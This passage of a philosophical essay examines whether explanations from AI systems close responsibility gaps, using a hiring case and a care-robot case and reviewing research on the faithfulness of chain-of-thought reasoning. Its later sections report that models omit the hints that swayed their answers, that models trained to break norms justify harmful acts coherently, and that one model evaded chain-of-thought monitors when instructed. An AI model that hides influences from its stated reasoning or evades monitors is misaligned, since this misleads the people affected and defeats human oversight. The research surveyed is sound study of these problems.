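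Perhaps April only needs someone answerable, who can give reasons and express regret. Baum and colleagues accept that this would help, but they think that discrimination makes resentment fitting and that April should have someone to resent. This is not wholly convincing, because if everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, April's wish for a culprit doesn't seem a good reason to arrange for there to be one. The first premise is more plausible as a demand about prevention. Whenever a system might seriously wrong someone, a human should be in a position to notice and stop it, and would deserve blame for failing to. On this reading, the main support for the premise is the argument from incentives.

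### Blaming the developers or the buyer

The obvious objection to the second premise is that April could blame the developers or the manager who bought the system. They would bear *indirect responsibility* for the outcome because they are at fault for something that led to it, such as careless testing.

Baum and colleagues doubt that this will work reliably. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the carmaker, the supplier of its sensors and the company that operates it can each blame the others. The people involved may also have been unaware of the danger through no fault of their own. For example, developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, so they can't easily test for bias against the groups concerned. And if a hiring system is the least biased one possible but still treats Black queer women from poor backgrounds unfairly in rare cases, its makers may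 have done nothing wrong. A human who makes each decision is easier to identify, and she sees the system's recommendation before it takes effect.

They also argue that if only the developer faced blame, the many companies using the system would have little reason to be careful with it.

These points show that indirect blame will sometimes fail, but the example of the best possible system also raises a problem for the argument. Baum and colleagues allow that such a system might be much better than a human. Giving Herbert the final say could then lead to more discrimination, and although there would be someone to blame for it, April would probably prefer a fair decision.

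They accept this reasoning for driverless cars. If the cars prove clearly safer than human drivers in some settings, and emergencies leave no time to hand over control with an explanation, it may be right to leave a responsibility gap open. They say the same about trivial decisions, such as which film to recommend, but not about autonomous weapons, because they think the stakes are too high. Hiring is neither trivial nor urgent, so they would keep Herbert. Whether they are right depends partly on whether Herbert, with explanations, would treat applicants more fairly than the system alone, which only evidence could settle.

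### What Herbert has to know

Suppose, then, that Herbert makes the final decision. The system recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women. A watchdog has accredited the system, so Herbert reasonably believes it has no such bias, and he follows the recommendation.

Whether Herbert is responsible depends on how we describe what he did. Baum and colleagues give the example of someone who flips a switch to turn on a light and, through circumstances she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She may be responsible for flipping the switch, but not for electrocuting her neighbour. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. Putting a human in charge of the decision has therefore not been enough alone to close the responsibility gap.

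An explanation could change this. If it showed that April's race had counted against her, Herbert would know that following the recommendation meant discriminating. If it showed instead that the system had relied on her university, hobbies and postcode, Herbert might notice that the university is historically Black and that most people in the neighbourhood are Black. He might then check how the system had rated similar applicants. He would at least be in a position to know that the rejection might well be discriminatory.

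How much he learns from the explanation depends on what he already knows. If he has never heard that a postcode can stand in for race, the explanation may not make him suspicious. Baum and colleagues accept that he might then be blameless, and suggest that someone else may be indirectly responsible for not making sure he was competent. That suggestion is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of responsibility they found so hard to assign, so explanation narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't always close it.

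### When Herbert and the system disagree

In a second version of the case, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April among his top three. She has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language, and has worked abroad. The system places her in its top ten but not its top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he ought to take the system's ranking seriously.

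Herbert cannot tell why the system's assessment of April differs from his own. The system may have a bug or a bias. It may also have detected that people with April's combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs, which would make her strengths a reason not to hire her. Baum and colleagues argue that because Herbert does not know which explanation is right, his choice is arbitrary whatever he does. Rejecting April might wrong her, and keeping her as a candidate might harm the company. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he could not tell which choice would do that.

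Baum and colleagues hold that such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because they are the cases in which the system is supposed to help. They argue that if Herbert can make a well-founded decision only when the system supports what he would have chosen anyway, he doesn't need it, and the company gains nothing from combining the two. This is overstated, because the system's agreement can justify greater confidence in his choice. But advice improves decisions mainly by changing people's minds, and Herbert needs to know when the system's advice should change his.

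### Relying on a good track record

Herbert could perhaps judge the system by its results. If it had been right in 80% of past disagreements, following it would not be arbitrary, even without an explanation. People use thermometers this way without knowing how they work.

Baum and colleagues concede that a track record, where one is available, reduces the problem. But Herbert's record may be as good as the system's, and it is often hard to tell whether someone has picked the best applicant, because the company rarely finds out how well rejected applicants would have done.

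A good average can also hide a bad record with a small group. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the system assesses 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 are Black women. It misjudges 10 of these women and 20 of the other 980 applicants, so it is right 97% of the time. Herbert has an excellent reason to trust it in general, yet its assessment of someone like April is no better than a coin toss. The company could calculate separate figures for each group, but it would need to choose the right groups and have enough cases in each.

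A track record can show that Herbert's choice to follow the system is justified rather than arbitrary, but it does not close the responsibility gap. If he relies on the system sensibly and it discriminates against April, he did not know that he was discriminating, so there is still no one to blame.

### Why reasons might be the best explanation

The fifth premise relies on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *normative reason* is a fact that favours an action, while a *motivating reason* is a consideration someone acted on, whether or not it was true. A person who eats spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason even though, as Baum and colleagues point out, her belief is false. They want systems to report motivating reasons because these can reveal mistakes. They count any information that plays the right part in producing a machine's recommendation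 as a motivating reason, so the machine need not be aware of it.

If Herbert could see the system's reasons, he could find the source of the disagreement. It might be a *disagreement of fact*. If he thinks April has more experience than the others and the system's data indicate that she has less, he can check her application. Or it might be a *disagreement of relation*, in which the same facts count differently for him and the system.

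Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a scandal in April's past. Her mother bribed Yale to admit her. In the system's assessment, the bribe cancels the value of April's Yale education and counts against her as evidence of poor integrity. Herbert, whom Baum and colleagues describe as a man of low moral character, agrees that Yale no longer counts. But he thinks the bribe shows that April comes from a rich, well-connected family and would be an asset to the company. The system's reasons might persuade him that integrity matters more, or he might stick to his view. Either way, he knows what he is doing and is responsible for it.

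They contrast this with a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result: "If her mother had not bribed the school, the system would have recommended April." Herbert can't tell from this whether the bribe cancelled the value of Yale, counted against April, or both. He accepts the first reason but rejects the second, so he would have to do more work to find out where he and the system differ.

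The example involves only a few facts, but Baum and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may use thousands or millions of parameters. They suggest building a simpler model that behaves similarly and taking the reasons from it, though these might not be the original system's real reasons. They also concede that other kinds of explanation could work if people interpret them properly. The fifth premise is therefore mostly a claim about which kind of explanation people find easiest to use, and researchers could test it by giving different explanations to people like Herbert.

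Even a complete list of reasons may not settle the disagreement because, as Kozlovski argues, reasons sometimes leave more than one option reasonable. This doesn't excuse Herbert, because he would know that both choices were defensible and could take responsibility for the one he made.

Kozlovski also applies the case to kinds of responsibility other than blame. He argues that without an explanation of the system's decision, Herbert is not answerable for the discrimination, because he can say why he followed the system but not why it rejected April. He also argues that the discrimination is not attributable to Herbert, since it doesn't express his values.

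### Whether knowledge is the right focus

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that philosophers have wrongly concentrated on knowledge and control, which they call a "red herring" because people often lack them too. Stereotypes, hunger and tiredness influence our decisions without our noticing, and we sometimes invent the reasons we give afterwards. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate. Still, even if Herbert used no software, he might reject April because of a bias he didn't know he had, and few people would conclude that nobody was responsible.

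The main example is a clinician who makes a wrong diagnosis and cannot say why, even in hindsight. She is still the one who must answer to the patient. In a second case, the patient uploads test results to an autonomous system and receives a wrong diagnosis. A medical professional on a team with engineers and data scientists checks samples of the system's results but never meets patients. It is unclear which team member, if any, owes this patient an answer.

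Vallor and Vierkant think the crucial difference is vulnerability. The patient trusted the clinician, whose reputation, job and confidence are at risk if she fails. The patient's distress can affect her and perhaps make her consult a colleague next time. The people behind the autonomous system are too far away to be affected in this way. To show that knowledge is not what matters, Vallor and Vierkant change the second case so that the medical professional invented, built and deployed the system by herself. She may have no idea why it went wrong, but she clearly must answer for it.

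This emphasis comes from the view that practices such as blame are justified partly because they make people more responsible in future. On this view, being a responsible agent is a skill, like mountain biking, that people maintain through practice and feedback. A machine cannot feel the resentment that provides this feedback, and neither can a developer who never hears from the people affected.

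Baum and colleagues could accept much of this. The clinician's case shows that someone can be answerable without knowing why she made a mistake, but Vallor and Vierkant allow that she may be blameless, and the third premise is about blame. Both also accept that the psychological findings don't conclusively refute the epistemic condition. Their view is harder to reconcile with Kozlovski's claim that Herbert is not even answerable. They understand answerability more broadly, so that someone who cannot give reasons can still owe an apology, a remedy or a change in how things are done, and Herbert could provide any of these.

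An explanation is not enough to make a human responsible. Suppose Herbert approves long lists of rejections with the system's reasons beside each name, and no applicant knows he exists. He may meet the epistemic condition, but April has no way to confront him. Vallor and Vierkant describe the opposite problem at an airline desk, where stranded passengers can easily find an employee, but automation has left her with little to do except direct them to an app. It would be unfair to get angry with her. A human who is supposed to bear responsibility should be reachable by the people affected and have the power to decide differently.

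### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) raise a broader challenge in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to close responsibility gaps, and they warn against "technical solutionism", the belief that a new technique can solve a social and political problem by itself.

They argue that explainability is not sufficient, partly because organisations can be as opaque as software. A system may also be understandable only after the event, and only to a few experts with plenty of time. That doesn't mean anybody could have predicted what it would do, or had the ability and awareness to prevent it. This is a good objection to the view that explainability automatically makes someone responsible. It is weaker against Baum and colleagues, who want the decision-maker to have the explanation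 before she decides, and claim only that it helps her meet one condition for responsibility.

The other half of the challenge is harder for them. A military commander who knows that a system is unpredictable and deploys it anyway can be to blame if it unlawfully kills civilians. So can the manager of a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. Neither needs an explanation of the system's choices to be blameworthy, because knowing its limitations is enough. Likewise, Herbert might be to blame in the case of disagreement, because he knows that such systems can have hidden biases and takes that risk with April's application.

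In Herbert's case, however, the risk may be reasonable. His system is accredited, and his own judgement may be biased too, so ignoring the system would not remove the risk of bias. Even if he was reckless, April's complaint is about discrimination, not recklessness. So although someone can be blamed for something without an explanation, blaming the decision-maker for the particular wrong may often require one, and Baum and colleagues need only this weaker claim.

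The disagreement has continued. According to Kozlovski, Santoni de Sio repeats in *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (2024) that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient. Brand argues in *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* (2022) that explainable AI is a "necessary input" to meaningful human control because it lets people justify what they do in morally important situations. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the commander might have been able to justify deploying an opaque system if its limitations had been harmless in the circumstances. The claim is more plausible for Herbert, who has to justify a decision about one person.

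### What the people affected are owed

Coeckelbergh (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that Herbert owes an explanation to the people his actions affect, as well as needing one himself. Responsibility involves an agent, who acts, and what Coeckelbergh calls a *responsibility patient*, who is affected and can demand reasons. A judge who relies on an algorithm to estimate the risk of reoffending, without knowing how it reached its estimate, doesn't fully know what she is doing and can't give the defendant a proper answer.

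This second ground avoids several of the objections above. A 97% track record might justify Herbert in following the system, but it does not explain why the system rejected April. She can ask for a reason whether or not anyone deserves blame, and someone can ask on her behalf if she is unable to.

It also affects who should explain and what the explanation should contain. In Coeckelbergh's view, humans should give the explanation, supported by systems that are transparent enough to let them do so. They need not describe every cause, only what the other person wants and needs to know, and developers should ask the people affected what that is. Herbert needs to know before the decision how much weight each reason had. Afterwards, April may mainly want to know whether her race or address counted against her. A system could give Herbert all the information he needs, but April would still get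 no explanation if he kept the reasons to himself.

Coeckelbergh's argument can also count against using a system at all. In high-frequency trading and some kinds of military defence, machines act so fast that it is always too late to ask "Why?" He thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation in such cases.

### Why an explanation is not yet accountability

If April is entitled to an answer, someone must be obliged to give it, and it must reach someone who can act on it. In *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues argue that people wrongly use "explainability" and "accountability" interchangeably, and that many AI systems lack channels for passing on feedback about decisions.

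They illustrate this with a cash machine run by two software agents. One deals with the customer, and the other, a parser, turns the typed amount into a number. A customer types "one hundred" instead of "100". The parser can report only that it found a letter at the start of the text. The report is correct but doesn't help anyone fix the problem, because the parser has no information about where the text came from or what it was for. The first agent has that information, so if it receives the report, it can ask the customer to type the amount again. If many customers make the same mistake, the first agent could bring in another component that can parse numbers written as words.

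Like Bovens, Baldoni and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship between an account-taker and an account-giver, but they also require the account-giver to have control over the process and be aware of the situation. They model this on organisations such as the United Nations Development Programme, where reports go to people who can interpret them and change how the organisation works.

Herbert's company might have explanations without any of this. Suppose the explanations show that the system has recommended rejecting 200 people because of their postcodes, and Herbert overrules it every time. If nobody is entitled to ask him about the pattern, and he can't report it to someone who can correct the system, the system will keep making the same recommendations to less careful colleagues. Conversely, the company could be accountable for using an opaque system, because a court could demand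 that it justify buying software whose recommendations nobody could explain.

Baldoni and colleagues mainly want to help systems improve, and they regard the common association of accountability with blame as only a partial view. Their account-givers can be software. This makes their notion of accountability weaker than Bovens's, which includes possible consequences for the actor, but they identify something that an explanation alone cannot supply.

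### Systems that act alone

All six steps of the argument were designed for a human who decides whether to follow a system's recommendation. Baum and colleagues think much of the argument also applies to a human who supervises a system and can intervene before its decisions take effect. She too could learn the system's reasons in time to use them.

The nurse on the other floor neither made the robot's decision nor supervised it, so she had no decision for an explanation to inform. The third, fourth and fifth premises therefore apply to nobody. The first two still apply, but they count against letting the robot act alone, because missing a heart tablet can be serious and there was time to message the nurse. The argument is thus mainly a reason to give an autonomous agent less autonomy. It does not show how an agent's explanation could make a human responsible for what the agent did on its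 own.

An explanation given afterwards comes too late to fix this, but Baum and colleagues say it may still help establish responsibility by showing what went wrong.

An explanation given after one decision can also affect who is responsible for the next. Suppose the manager reads in the robot's report that it treats every "not now" as a refusal. If she leaves the robot unchanged and another patient misses a dose, she will resemble the car manager who knew about the vehicle's limitations. She will be blameworthy for the second decision because she learned about the problem from the explanation of the first.

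This is probably the most useful extension of the argument to autonomous agents, but it requires somebody to read the report and have the authority to act on it. The robot's behaviour must also be stable enough that an explanation of what it did one night helps predict what it will do the next, which is doubtful if the robot keeps adjusting its own settings. Even a manager who understands the robot may be unable to control what it does.

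## Whether an explanation reports the real reasons

A manager who reads that the robot treats every "not now" as a refusal can fix the problem only if the robot really does this. Similarly, suppose Herbert read that the system had marked April down for lack of experience, when the real reason was her postcode. He would probably be less likely to notice the discrimination than if he had no explanation.

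*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the choice. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which says that a faithful explanation matches the model's true reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to the person who receives it. A printout of every calculation inside the robot would be faithful, but the daughter couldn't understand it. A fluent sentence about her mother's rights might convince her even if it were false.

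### Two robots with the same explanation

Suppose two nursing homes use robots that look identical. In each home, a clear-headed patient refuses her heart tablet while the nurse is busy. Both robots accept the refusal and give the same explanation: "I did not call the nurse because the patient understood the risk, and a competent adult may refuse treatment."

Robot A estimates whether the patient understands the risk and calls the nurse if the patient doesn't. Robot B checks only whether the nurse is busy, and a separate language program then writes a suitable reason. The table shows what each robot would do in four situations.

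| Patient | Nurse | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the risk | Busy | Accepts the refusal | Accepts the refusal |
| Understands the risk | Free | Accepts the refusal | Calls the nurse |
| Confused | Busy | Calls the nurse | Accepts the refusal |
| Confused | Free | Calls the nurse | Calls the nurse |

Only the situation in the top row occurred, so the inspectorate has two identical decisions with identical explanations. Robot A's explanation is a good guide to what to investigate. The inspectorate can ask how the robot estimated the patient's understanding and who decided how much understanding was enough. It can also infer that the robot would have called the nurse for a confused patient.

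Robot B's explanation would mislead the inspectorate on both points. Nobody would question the person who decided that the robot should not disturb a busy nurse, and confused patients would remain at risk. The explanation still contains a reasonable justification, because the patient understood the risk and had a right to refuse. The inspectorate can check both facts and may conclude that nobody wronged her.

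Nguyen and colleagues argue that this kind of check is what accountability requires. On their reading of Bovens, a forum judges the explanation an actor offers rather than processes it cannot observe, so a rationale is useful even if the system composed it afterwards. This seems right for judging whether a choice was justifiable. But Bovens's forum may also question whether the information it receives is adequate, and the information Robot B gives is inadequate. A tribunal would want to know if a human manager had cited the patient's competence when her real aim was to save on staff.

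### Rudin's criticism of explanations given afterwards

A program that derives its verdict and its reasons from one formal model, as HERA does, cannot have Robot B's problem. Learned systems can have it, partly because their explanations often come from a second process. One example is the simpler model that Baum and colleagues suggested building to imitate systems like Herbert's.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using such explanations for high-stakes decisions. She pointed out that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person relying on it usually can't tell when.

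One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists approximated its scores with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replied that the formula did not show that COMPAS used race, because the scores might depend on age and criminal record in a way the formula was too simple to capture. She recommends using models that people can understand directly, and thinks they often lose little or no accuracy.

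A defender of later explanations can reply that the remedy is not always available. Rudin's case is most convincing when the data consist of a few meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and number of arrests. A robot must process speech to interpret a mumbled "not now", and a short list of rules is unlikely to do that well.

Another reply is that an imperfect explanation can be useful if we know how imperfect it is. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, mention measures of an explanation's stability, consistency and fidelity to the original model. They also argue that people can trust an opaque moral agent if it combines principles fixed in advance with learning from data. People can then compare its choices with those the principles recommend.

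These replies help someone deciding whether to buy a system more than they help the daughter. She cannot tell from an average fidelity of 90% whether her mother's case was one of the exceptions. Comparing choices with principles has a similar limit. In two of the four situations, Robot B does what a principle of respecting competent refusals recommends, but for an unrelated reason.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

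Language models seem to offer a way round Rudin's objection, because many of them write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the text is more than a report composed afterwards. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking out loud, which often, but not always, gives some insight into the person's reasoning.

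However, the model also performs internal calculations on the original question at every step as it writes the text, and these may favour an answer that the text then merely justifies. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one such model, found that the model's final answer did not always result from its chain of thought.

The table of the two robots suggests how to test this. A tester can run the robot again with everything the same except that the patient is confused. If the robot now calls the nurse and says that the patient did not understand the risk, the choice and the stated reason have both changed, which supports the original explanation. If it still accepts the refusal, the patient's understanding probably wasn't the reason. The tester can then return to the original case and change only the nurse's workload, so that she is free. If the choice changes but the explanation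 never mentions her workload, it has left out something that affected the choice.

Researchers often apply this test to language models by planting a hint:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. They select the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
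4. They check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint in those cases.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured it for 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, using 498 academic questions and six kinds of hint. The experiment took 41,832 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 switched answers Young analysed. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

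The models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of switches when it claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it claimed that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. This pattern would be bad in a care robot, which is more likely to defer to a doctor or repeat its own past decisions than to use unauthorised information.

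These rates also depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. The figures above come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's other procedure searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. This gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor's opinion. A model that mentions the professor but claims to have worked out the answer independently would pass the phrase search but probably fail the first procedure, which is stricter. So none of these percentages is a settled measure of how faithful a model is.

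A forum should also know whether it is reading a model's reasoning or its final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a model answering a multiple-choice question may simply have little reason to describe what influenced it. In either case, a daughter who receives only the robot's final statement could miss something recorded in its reasoning, so the inspectorate should ask for both.

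### What the test misses

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test doesn't distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones, since a short text can't mention everything that influenced an answer. They first repeated the test on three fairly small models and got the usual discouraging result, with at least 80% of the switched answers failing. They then applied two other tests to the failures.

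One test replaces the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning must have contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60% did. The other test alters the model so that it "unlearns" one step of its reasoning, then checks whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the explanations the researchers could test this way passed. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could affect the answer by changing the written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

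To find out whether models could mention the hint if given more chances, they asked each question many times. If n of the responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the estimated probability that at least one of k responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that 10 responses switched and 2 of them mentioned the hint. A single response has a 20% chance of mentioning it. With five responses, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

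With the professor's hint, this probability was close to 90% for one model after 16 responses, but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the researchers hid the hint in the question's formatting or data labels, extra responses made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

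This is a fair defence of chains of thought as a research tool, since a researcher can collect 16 of them, but the daughter gets only one. If Robot B had written only "She understood the risk, and a competent adult may refuse treatment," the explanation would have been true but would still have misled the daughter about why nobody called the nurse. For accountability, omitting the deciding factor can be as bad as lying about it.

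The test also detects only influences that somebody thinks of changing. It can fail, too, when two factors are each enough to produce the choice. Imagine a third robot that accepts a refusal if the patient understands the risk *or* the nurse is busy. Both were true on the night in question, so changing either one alone would leave the robot's choice the same, and a tester might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The tester would have to change both together to see a different choice.

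A robot that keeps adjusting its own settings may behave differently by the time the inspectorate arrives than it did at nine o'clock. The home would need a copy of the software and settings from that evening, along with whatever the sensors recorded.

Some models pass faithfulness checks in which researchers change the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) altered the answer options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct option or turning it into a false statement. The models passed all its checks, and the paper treats their reasoning as "soft evidence" of how they reach answers. That seems about right, because there were few questions and the models had already answered them all correctly.

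### Evidence from moral questions

None of those questions asked for a moral choice, but a small experiment in *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios, did. Experts in moral philosophy wrote arguments for both sides of 30 two-option dilemmas, and the researchers replaced three models' own reasoning with these arguments. The models changed their choice in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases when the argument supported the other option, compared with 1.3% to 9.6% when it supported the option they had already chosen.

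*MoReBench* takes this as a sign that chains of thought are probably faithful in moral cases. The result does show that written reasoning can control the choice. But a model that follows an argument someone supplies might still choose first when it writes its own, and fit the argument to the choice. And if a good argument for either side is enough to determine the choice, the forum also needs to know why the model wrote this argument and not the opposite one, which may not be clear from the argument itself.

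In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the kinds of reasons that models give. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other language models classified more than 600 responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The models reasoned at similarly high stages whatever the dilemma.

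In some models, the chosen action seemed to belong to a lower Kohlberg stage than the reasons given for it. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and regard it as a form of incoherence. The finding is hard to interpret because the stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same action with reasons from different stages. The study also didn't test what caused the choices. The uniformity of the reasons is more informative, because if a robot cites human dignity whatever it decides, the inspectorate learns very little from its explanation of any particular decision.

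Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make moral verdicts more stable, either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four reasoning models on 1,200 cases and found that their verdicts still depended substantially on how the researchers laid out the question. One model repeatedly broke off to consider alternatives, which made its reasoning longer but not its conclusions consistent. If the order of the instructions affects a verdict but the stated reasons mention only the facts of the case, those reasons omit an influence that no one would accept as a justification.

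### How training and instructions change the reasons

Developers and customers can also change the reasons a model gives. Nguyen and colleagues showed this in *Follow the Norm* (August 2026), using the models they had trained to follow or break norms of fairness. They wrote 100 dilemmas in which a model had to choose whether to reveal or conceal something. In one type, an assistant discovers a secret its user is keeping from a partner. In the other, an administrator learns that favouritism decided an appointment.

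They also varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model gets from whoever deploys it. In one condition they instructed the model to follow norms such as honesty and fairness, in another they instructed it to break them, and in a third they used no such prompt. Two of the researchers then classified a sample of the justifications without knowing which condition each came from.

For the model LLaMA, the sample contained 20 justifications from each of nine conditions. With no prompt, 40% of the original version's justifications appealed to safety rules and another 40% to moral principles. For the version trained to break norms, 85% appealed to self-interest, typically the need to protect someone's reputation. But when this version was prompted to follow the norms, all of its justifications cited moral principles. When the original version was prompted to break norms, 85% of its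 justifications cited self-interest.

The other models responded differently. Qwen mostly kept giving moral reasons after the norm-breaking training (about 70% with no prompt), while Pixtral often wrote incoherent ones. The trained models may have learned a style along with the norms, because a single language model wrote all the norm-breaking examples and its scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the others.

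Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the justifications gave the real reasons, but their results show that a forum can't interpret a justification properly without the training data and the system prompt. If the care robot's maker demonstrates it to the inspectorate under a prompt about dignity and honesty, the robot may give quite different reasons from those it gave on the ward. The inspectorate should insist on the prompt the home was using that night and ask who wrote it.

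An agent can also give a coherent justification for an action that breaks the correct norm. When the norm-breaking version of LLaMA answered 1,819 questions, 63.4% of its responses failed to follow the correct norm but were internally consistent, meaning that the stated rule matched the action. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a clear and consistent case for a harmful action is harder to contest than a muddled one.

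### Reasoning that may become harder to read

Companies also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. A model's *monitorability* is how well this works. It is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit a good deal and still contain enough for a monitor to notice misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. Other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

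Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a longer-term worry among several safety experts that other companies would copy and extend Astra's design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. This hasn't happened, but the possibility is a reason not to rest accountability entirely on a readable log. Even if nobody could read a model's reasoning, people could still change its inputs and observe its choices.

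### Whether people meet the standard

As Vallor and Vierkant pointed out, people sometimes invent their reasons afterwards too. Vijayaraghavan and Badea cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that people often make moral judgements quickly and emotionally, and come up with reasons later. A nurse who says she left a patient alone to respect the patient's wishes may really have done it because she was tired. No tribunal could expect her explanation to match her real reasons perfectly, so it would be odd to demand this of a robot.

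This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't make Robot B's explanation acceptable. A nurse's stated reason is useful even if it describes her psychology poorly, because giving it commits her to a norm. If she overrides a similar refusal the next week, her colleagues can point out the inconsistency, and she will have to defend the difference or change what she does. Robot B's explanation has no such effect, because the program that writes it doesn't influence whether the robot calls the nurse. Engineers could perhaps build a robot whose stated reasons constrained its later choices, and its explanations would then deserve more weight.

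Tribunals check a nurse's account against the records, other witnesses and her past conduct. The inspectorate can do the same with a robot, and it can also rerun the robot through the same evening with a single fact changed, which is impossible with a person. If the home and the maker have kept what these checks require, the inspectorate doesn't have to take an explanation on trust. If they haven't, it can ask them why.

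## How explanations change whom people trust and blame

The inspectorate can rerun the care robot with one fact changed, but the daughter has only what the robot and the home tell her. She will use that to judge how wrong the choice was, whether she would trust the robot with her mother again, and whether to be angry with the nurse, the manager or the maker. An explanation can change each of these judgements even if it does not give the real reasons for the choice.

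### What a justification adds

The robot could tell her only that her mother said "not now" and that further reminders seldom help, or it could also justify its choice by adding that a competent adult may refuse treatment. In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Phillips and Malle (2025) tested whether adding a justification matters to the people who hear it. They point out that norms often conflict, so a robot that follows one may have to violate another, and some people will disapprove whatever it does.

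In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than plain explanations did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for violating a particular norm but at the same time credit it with a general competence to make trustworthy decisions. The daughter could think that the robot should have called the nurse and still believe that it usually takes the right things into account.

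When a colleague justifies a decision well, we can fairly safely infer that they are competent in general. A nurse who can explain why a patient's wishes outweighed one dose has probably thought about such cases before and will do so again. The inference is much less safe with Robot B, because its stated reasons have no influence on what it does. If the daughter judged Robot B by its explanations, she would credit it with a competence it lacks.

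### Other attempts to repair trust

Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021), a robot did something morally ambiguous and explained it in one of five ways: as advancing its own interests, as helping others, or as the good, logical or normal thing to do. When participants watched the robot on video, the explanation had no significant effect on their moral judgements or trust. It had limited effects when the robot was in the room. Participants held the robot less responsible for behaviour that concerned people's liberty when it explained that behaviour as normal. Those who would have explained the behaviour differently also preferred to keep a greater distance from the robot.

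These results may be compatible with those of Phillips and Malle. Perhaps only specific reasons have much effect. "It was the good thing to do" expresses a general kind of motive, whereas "a competent adult may refuse treatment" expresses a value that bears on this refusal and that the daughter can argue with. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in other ways.

The explanation the daughter needs also depends on what went wrong. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, distinguished harm caused by a mistaken assessment, such as failing to detect a threat, from harm caused by a choice, such as taking the faster route instead of the safer one. The missed dose could be either kind of harm. If the care robot mistook "later" for a refusal, the daughter needs to hear that this was a mistake and what will prevent another. If it correctly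 identified a refusal and put her mother's right to choose first, she needs a justification.

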